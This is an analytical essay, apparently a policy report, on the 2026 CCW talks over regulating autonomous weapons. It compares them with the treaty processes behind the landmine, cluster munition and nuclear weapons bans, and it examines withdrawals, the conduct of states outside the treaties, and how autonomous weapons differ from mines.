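Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates heard that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

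The news agencies confirm the main points of Løvold's account. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report, says that Russian opposition weakened the agreement, which left open whether future rules would be binding. The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and report in 2028. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, described the task as drafting an international instrument over two years.

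### What a vote would have changed

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW has 128 parties, so a two-thirds majority of all of them would be 86. Any of the 98 states that had not joined the CCW could not vote, but the supporters would still have reached 86 if there were no more than 12 such states.

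The 98 states probably would have had enough votes. Of the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted in September as ready to negotiate, 70 were parties to the CCW. If the same proportion held among the 98, about 90 could vote, slightly more than necessary. The threshold would be lower if the parties counted only votes for and against, as many UN bodies do. If 110 parties cast such votes, 74 in favor would be enough.

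This estimate assumes that each government would vote in line with its statements. Some governments that favour a treaty might abstain to avoid overriding the United States or breaking with the CCW's practice. France and Germany could have voted for or against a text that promised a binding protocol.

A successful vote would have given the GGE a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and the references to prohibitions and restrictions could have stayed in. On the usual reading of Article 8, adopting the protocol would still have required consensus. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the vote would not have created obligations for Russia or the United States.

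Voting could also weaken the main argument for the CCW, which is that the major powers take part. They do so knowing that nobody can outvote them. If they walked out after losing a vote, a treaty made in the CCW would have much the same membership as one made elsewhere. But they might well stay, as they do in the General Assembly, where they regularly lose votes.

### What each side can claim

The week in Geneva strongly supports Reaching Critical Will's complaint about consensus. Most participants wanted a binding protocol on Tuesday, but by Saturday they had accepted a text that promised neither a protocol nor any prohibition, which is hard to explain without the veto.

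But four states in the majority, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their positions in the final hours, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. Acheson had criticised this preference for "something rather than nothing" in 2021. If the supporters had refused the final wording, the GGE would have had no new mandate, and they would have had a clear reason to negotiate elsewhere. Now a cautious government has a reason to wait until 2028, which may be the most damaging part of the outcome for Reaching Critical Will's strategy.

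A defender of the CCW can answer that the mandate is still the most ambitious one the GGE has had. The parties asked the group for "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements of an instrument" in 2023 (United Nations, 2022; United Nations, 2025), and have now asked for the instrument itself. The United States wanted five years and optional guidelines, but got two years and a text that does not rule out binding law.

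The verb "elaborate" does not prevent a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024. The word "instrument" is a bigger problem because it leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. The cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing one, but the GGE will have to decide this by consensus, and Turkey and others are already opposed.

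Opinion was divided on how much the parties had achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could also be seen as falling short, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. A diplomat told AFP that the military powers had put up many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility". The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome, and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, who wrote with Acheson about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and later founded Lex International, thought the parties had put the problem off for two more years.

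Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere, as the Future of Life Institute also urged. He did not name a government that would convene such talks. The seven states behind the October proposal are the obvious candidates, but they had asked for a CCW protocol, and four of them had just helped rescue the CCW process.

In September, Panama had asked the parties to explore another route, Article 8, under which a majority can require a conference on a new protocol. It also doubted that the GGE was worth keeping without a negotiating mandate, and proposed cutting its meetings to at most five days if it only repeated earlier work. Supporters could still request an Article 8 conference before 2028, though opponents would surely reply that the parties had just agreed to let the GGE finish first.

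## What the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons show

No government has yet offered to host negotiations on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, so the case for such talks depends largely on earlier treaties banning other weapons. In December 2021 Acheson called the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons effective products of democratic processes and offered them as a model for autonomous weapons.

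The strategy depends on two claims. The first is that willing states can produce a treaty without the major military powers, and the second is that the treaty then changes what governments do, even those that never join it. The three finished treaties prove the first claim. The evidence for the second is mixed, and some of it has weakened since Acheson wrote.

### How the three treaties came about

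Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) gives the history of all three bans. The CCW's first review conference, which ended in 1996, tightened the rules on landmines without banning them. That October, 75 governments that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. After further meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, governments adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 121 states signed it in Ottawa that December.

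Norway used the same model for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2006, months after Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon, several states at the CCW's third review conference rejected a proposal to negotiate a protocol. On the last day, Norway announced that it would hold its own talks. Only 25 states had supported a Swedish declaration on the subject at the conference, and some campaigners feared that too few would come to the talks in Oslo. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed Norway's goal of a ban by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008.

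The nuclear ban, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), needed more preparation. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people. In 2015 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on nuclear arms, failed to reach consensus at their review conference. The General Assembly then set up a working group, which recommended negotiations, and 123 states voted in 2016 to convene them. The negotiating conference met for one week in March 2017 and three more in June and July.

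| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | TPNW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked forum | CCW | CCW | Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings |
| Who convened the talks | Canada and a core group | Norway and a core group | UN General Assembly |
| Launch to adoption | October 1996 – September 1997 | February 2007 – May 2008 | December 2016 – July 2017 |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds majority, never used | Two-thirds majority, never used | Two-thirds majority, used |
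| Adoption | 120 states took part, no vote | 107 states, by acclamation | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstention |
| Parties | 166 in 2025, before five withdrawals | 112 in September 2025 | 75 in September 2026 |

The short time spans make the nuclear process in particular look faster than it was, because they leave out the years in which governments built support for it. The nuclear weapons treaty also has the fewest members of the three. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, counts another 25 states that have signed but not ratified it.

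### Independent talks or a General Assembly mandate

In an independent process, the governments that convene the talks decide who may negotiate. Before the Oslo conference of 1997, states had to sign a declaration committing them to a treaty that year, and those that refused could attend only as observers. Norway and its partners set a similar condition for Dublin. Acheson describes the processes as open to all interested states, and any could attend, but only those that accepted the conditions could take part in decisions.

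The core group in the cluster munitions talks also wrote the drafts itself. It avoided the usual UN practice of putting every rival wording in brackets, which keeps weak options in the text until somebody agrees to drop them. Opponents in Dublin had to win support for a change and could not rely on withholding agreement, as opponents in the GGE can.

The General Assembly can convene negotiations by majority vote, and every UN member may take part, including opponents of a treaty. No single government has to host the talks or persuade others that the forum is legitimate. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the nuclear ban negotiations in 2017, which made the text easier to finish. But the United States and Russia have attended the GGE for years, and they might well attend General Assembly talks on autonomous weapons and argue for a weaker treaty, even if they could no longer block it.

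Campaigners had less access to the nuclear weapons negotiations, which the UN General Assembly mandated, than to the cluster munitions negotiations. In Dublin, where states negotiated the cluster munitions ban, campaigners could do almost everything except formally propose wording and adopt the treaty. In the nuclear negotiations in New York, they and the Red Cross had to leave the room for the final drafting. Reaching Critical Will depends on open meetings, so this is a disadvantage of the General Assembly route it recommended in 2024.

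Some governments worry that a treaty negotiated outside the UN would carry less authority. Human Rights Watch replies that the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties and convenes their meetings. The Mine Ban Treaty also has many more parties than the CCW.

### What the processes had in common

Human Rights Watch wrote its 2022 report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. They identify four things that the processes shared and the CCW lacked:

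- a common purpose, which states accepted before they began negotiating;
- decisions by vote if necessary;
- clear and ambitious deadlines;
- the inclusion of many kinds of states, international organisations, survivors and campaigners.

The list is plausible, but it is drawn from three successes, and failed attempts would be just as informative. In 2005 Canada and five other countries drafted a General Assembly resolution to start work on subjects the Conference on Disarmament had left untouched for years. Powerful states complained in Ottawa, Canada withdrew its support, and the other five gave up. The group had a common purpose and a forum that could decide by vote, but it lost the government that was leading it.

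Common purpose probably matters most of the four. States never had to vote on the landmine or cluster munition treaties, although the possibility of a vote gave opponents a reason to compromise. The nuclear ban did need a vote in 2017, because the Netherlands opposed it and could have blocked it under a consensus rule. Yet the parties to that treaty now manage well with consensus. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

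States achieved this common purpose partly by leaving out those that did not share it, and defenders of the CCW object to that exclusion. Human Rights Watch replies that over half of the countries with cluster munition stockpiles, and two-thirds of the producers and users, took part in the Oslo process. This is a good answer for cluster munitions but does not help with nuclear weapons, and China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of all three treaties.

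Enough states already support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Theorists of international norms have suggested that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of all states, or around 65 countries, support it, including some influential ones. In November 2026, 98 countries supported a binding instrument. Norway started with far fewer. The supporters still lack a government that will do what Canada and Norway did and set a date and city for treaty talks.

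Campaigners for an autonomous weapons treaty have also waited much longer. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed review conference. The autonomous weapons campaign has now been through three, in 2016, 2021 and 2026.

### Conduct inside and outside the treaties

Governments that joined the two conventional weapons treaties have mostly done what they promised. In 2022, Human Rights Watch credited the Mine Ban Treaty with the destruction of more than 55 million mines. By then the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, including 178 million submunitions. They have since destroyed the rest, and none has used, acquired or transferred the weapon since joining, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the campaign's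 annual survey. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres of land in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines.

Some of the governments that joined these treaties would never have used the weapons anyway, so their good record overstates the treaties' effect. But destroying a stockpile costs money and is hard to reverse, and so many governments probably would not have done it in the same period without a treaty.

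The record of states outside the treaties matters more for autonomous weapons, because the leading developers would probably not join. Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that the bans had stigmatised landmines and cluster munitions, and that many of the 47 states that had cluster munitions but had not joined the ban were phasing them out. Scholars have similarly found that the Mine Ban Treaty restrained governments that never signed it. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

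The claim that these bans also restrain countries outside them is harder to defend now. Landmine Monitor (2025) found extensive use of antipersonnel mines by Myanmar and Russia, neither of which is a party to the mine ban. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) also lists Iran, North Korea and armed groups in at least 13 countries as users. According to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), five countries used cluster munitions in 2025 (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine), and none had signed the convention banning them.

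The trade in cluster munitions has also revived. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions and transfer them to the United States. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. The same publication reports signs that North Korea has supplied Russia. If the stigma had taken hold, such deals should have been too embarrassing to make, at least for the United States.

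Casualties have risen as well. Landmines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties for 2025, the highest figure since 2020. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026).

These totals are a poor test of the treaties. The landmine figure includes unexploded ordnance that the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover, and weapons that armies laid decades ago still kill people. Most of the recent cluster munition casualties come from one war, and neither side has joined the convention. The figures do show that the bans have not protected people from governments that reject them. Nobody knows how many more of those governments would have used the weapons if the treaties had not existed.

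### The withdrawals

Six recent withdrawals are a more direct test because the governments had accepted the bans. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so (Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Mine Ban Treaty would now have 161 parties if no other state has joined or left since.

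All five countries border Russia, and their governments cited the military threat from it, according to The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* (2025). Lithuania had already given much the same reason for leaving the cluster munitions ban. Ukraine is still a party to the Mine Ban Treaty but has tried to suspend it during the war. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful under the treaty.

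The five governments at least left the treaty openly and gave the required six months' notice before they rearmed. They evidently thought they could not have mines without breaking their promise, so the treaty constrained them while they belonged to it. But it constrained them least when they felt most threatened, which is when a weapons ban is most needed.

Acheson's account of sovereignty suggests that governments may leave a treaty as freely as they join it, provided they cannot stop others from keeping it. Reaching Critical Will, an anti-militarist programme, also rejects the premise that more weapons make a country safer. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines takes a stricter line in ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), demanding an end to landmine use by anyone "under any circumstances". Humanity & Inclusion (2026), one of the campaign's founding members, wants states to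 condemn every use of cluster munitions, whether or not the user has joined the convention banning them.

These are good reasons for the remaining parties to stay, but they are less likely to persuade a defence ministry in Warsaw or Helsinki. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need to persuade such governments, which are not hostile to humanitarian law but are not confident that they can do without a new weapon.

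### The nuclear-armed states and the TPNW

Of the three bans, the nuclear ban provides the weakest evidence of influence on states that have not joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. When the treaty was adopted in 2017, the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they did not intend ever to join. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states have continued to resist disarmament commitments and have increased spending on their arsenals.

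The parties acknowledged this at their review conference in New York. In their declaration, they rejected nuclear deterrence and expressed alarm that states were relying on it more and modernising their arsenals, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report. They also agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a decision on a trust fund to pay for it.

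It is hard to name a decision about nuclear forces that any nuclear-armed state has made differently because of the ban. Campaigners can fairly reply that the ban has been in force for only five years, and that the older Non-Proliferation Treaty has not brought disarmament either. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes how the parties to that older treaty remained divided six months after their 2026 review conference. But if the states developing autonomous weapons respond to a treaty as the nuclear-armed states have responded to the ban, it would bind mainly states that were not going to build the weapons.

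### Are autonomous weapons too different?

Even a strong record on landmines would not show that the same strategy would work for autonomous weapons if they are a different kind of problem. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer criticise an argument that campaigners carried over from the earlier bans, that the weapon cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. Under that argument, a machine that could distinguish them would be acceptable. Rosert and Sauer prefer to start from human dignity, as Acheson does.

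Rosert and Sauer doubt whether a strategy designed for mines suits autonomous weapons, which differ from mines in at least four ways, but they do not oppose new law. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer considers regulation difficult but feasible, and he belongs to a scientists' group that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

A landmine is a type of object, while autonomy is a function that can be added to drones, missiles, vehicles or ships. The same weapon may select its own targets on one mission and follow an operator's commands on the next. This makes it difficult to draw a clear line between forbidden and permitted weapons, which the earlier campaigns relied on to create stigma. Campaigners have therefore asked for a rule about human control instead of a ban on a whole category. The GGE's characterisation of September 2026, which is based on what a system can do, shows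 that states can describe the function well enough to begin negotiating. But because autonomy is a function, governments could not prove compliance by destroying stockpiles, and destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the earlier treaties worked.

This also makes violations harder to see. An inspector can identify a mine, and a surgeon can recognise the injury it causes, but a drone that chose its own target may look identical to one under remote control and leave the same kind of crater. The landmine and cluster munition treaties also rely mainly on governments' own reports and on monitoring by civil society, as campaigners can point out, but those monitors have physical remains to examine. For autonomous weapons they would need software, mission records or testimony from the crew, which armies rarely share. Use in war has changed this difference less than the other three.

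The campaign also had no victims to show when it began in 2013. Photographs of amputees and data from field hospitals had turned landmines from an ordinary defensive weapon into a humanitarian scandal. Opponents of a treaty could dismiss killer robots as science fiction. Campaigners answered that the purpose was to act before people died, and cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent.

That difference has partly disappeared. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and there have since been many reports of drones in Ukraine that complete their attacks autonomously. It is now hard to call the subject futuristic. But the victims are still hard to count, because an autonomous weapon leaves no characteristic injury and investigators must first establish whether a person or a machine chose the target.

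Campaigners against landmines could cite studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Armed forces, however, expect autonomous weapons to let them react faster, use fewer soldiers and keep fighting when an enemy jams their communications, and experience in Ukraine has strengthened that expectation. Human Rights Watch replies that autonomous weapons also threaten the states that build them, because they could lead to arms races and spread to armed groups, and that a treaty is the best way to limit both risks.

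The reply gives governments a reason to want common limits, but little reason to accept them before their rivals do. Campaigners thought they had disproved the military value of mines, yet Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abandoned the ban on them. These countries would presumably be more reluctant to renounce a weapon that they can see working across the border.
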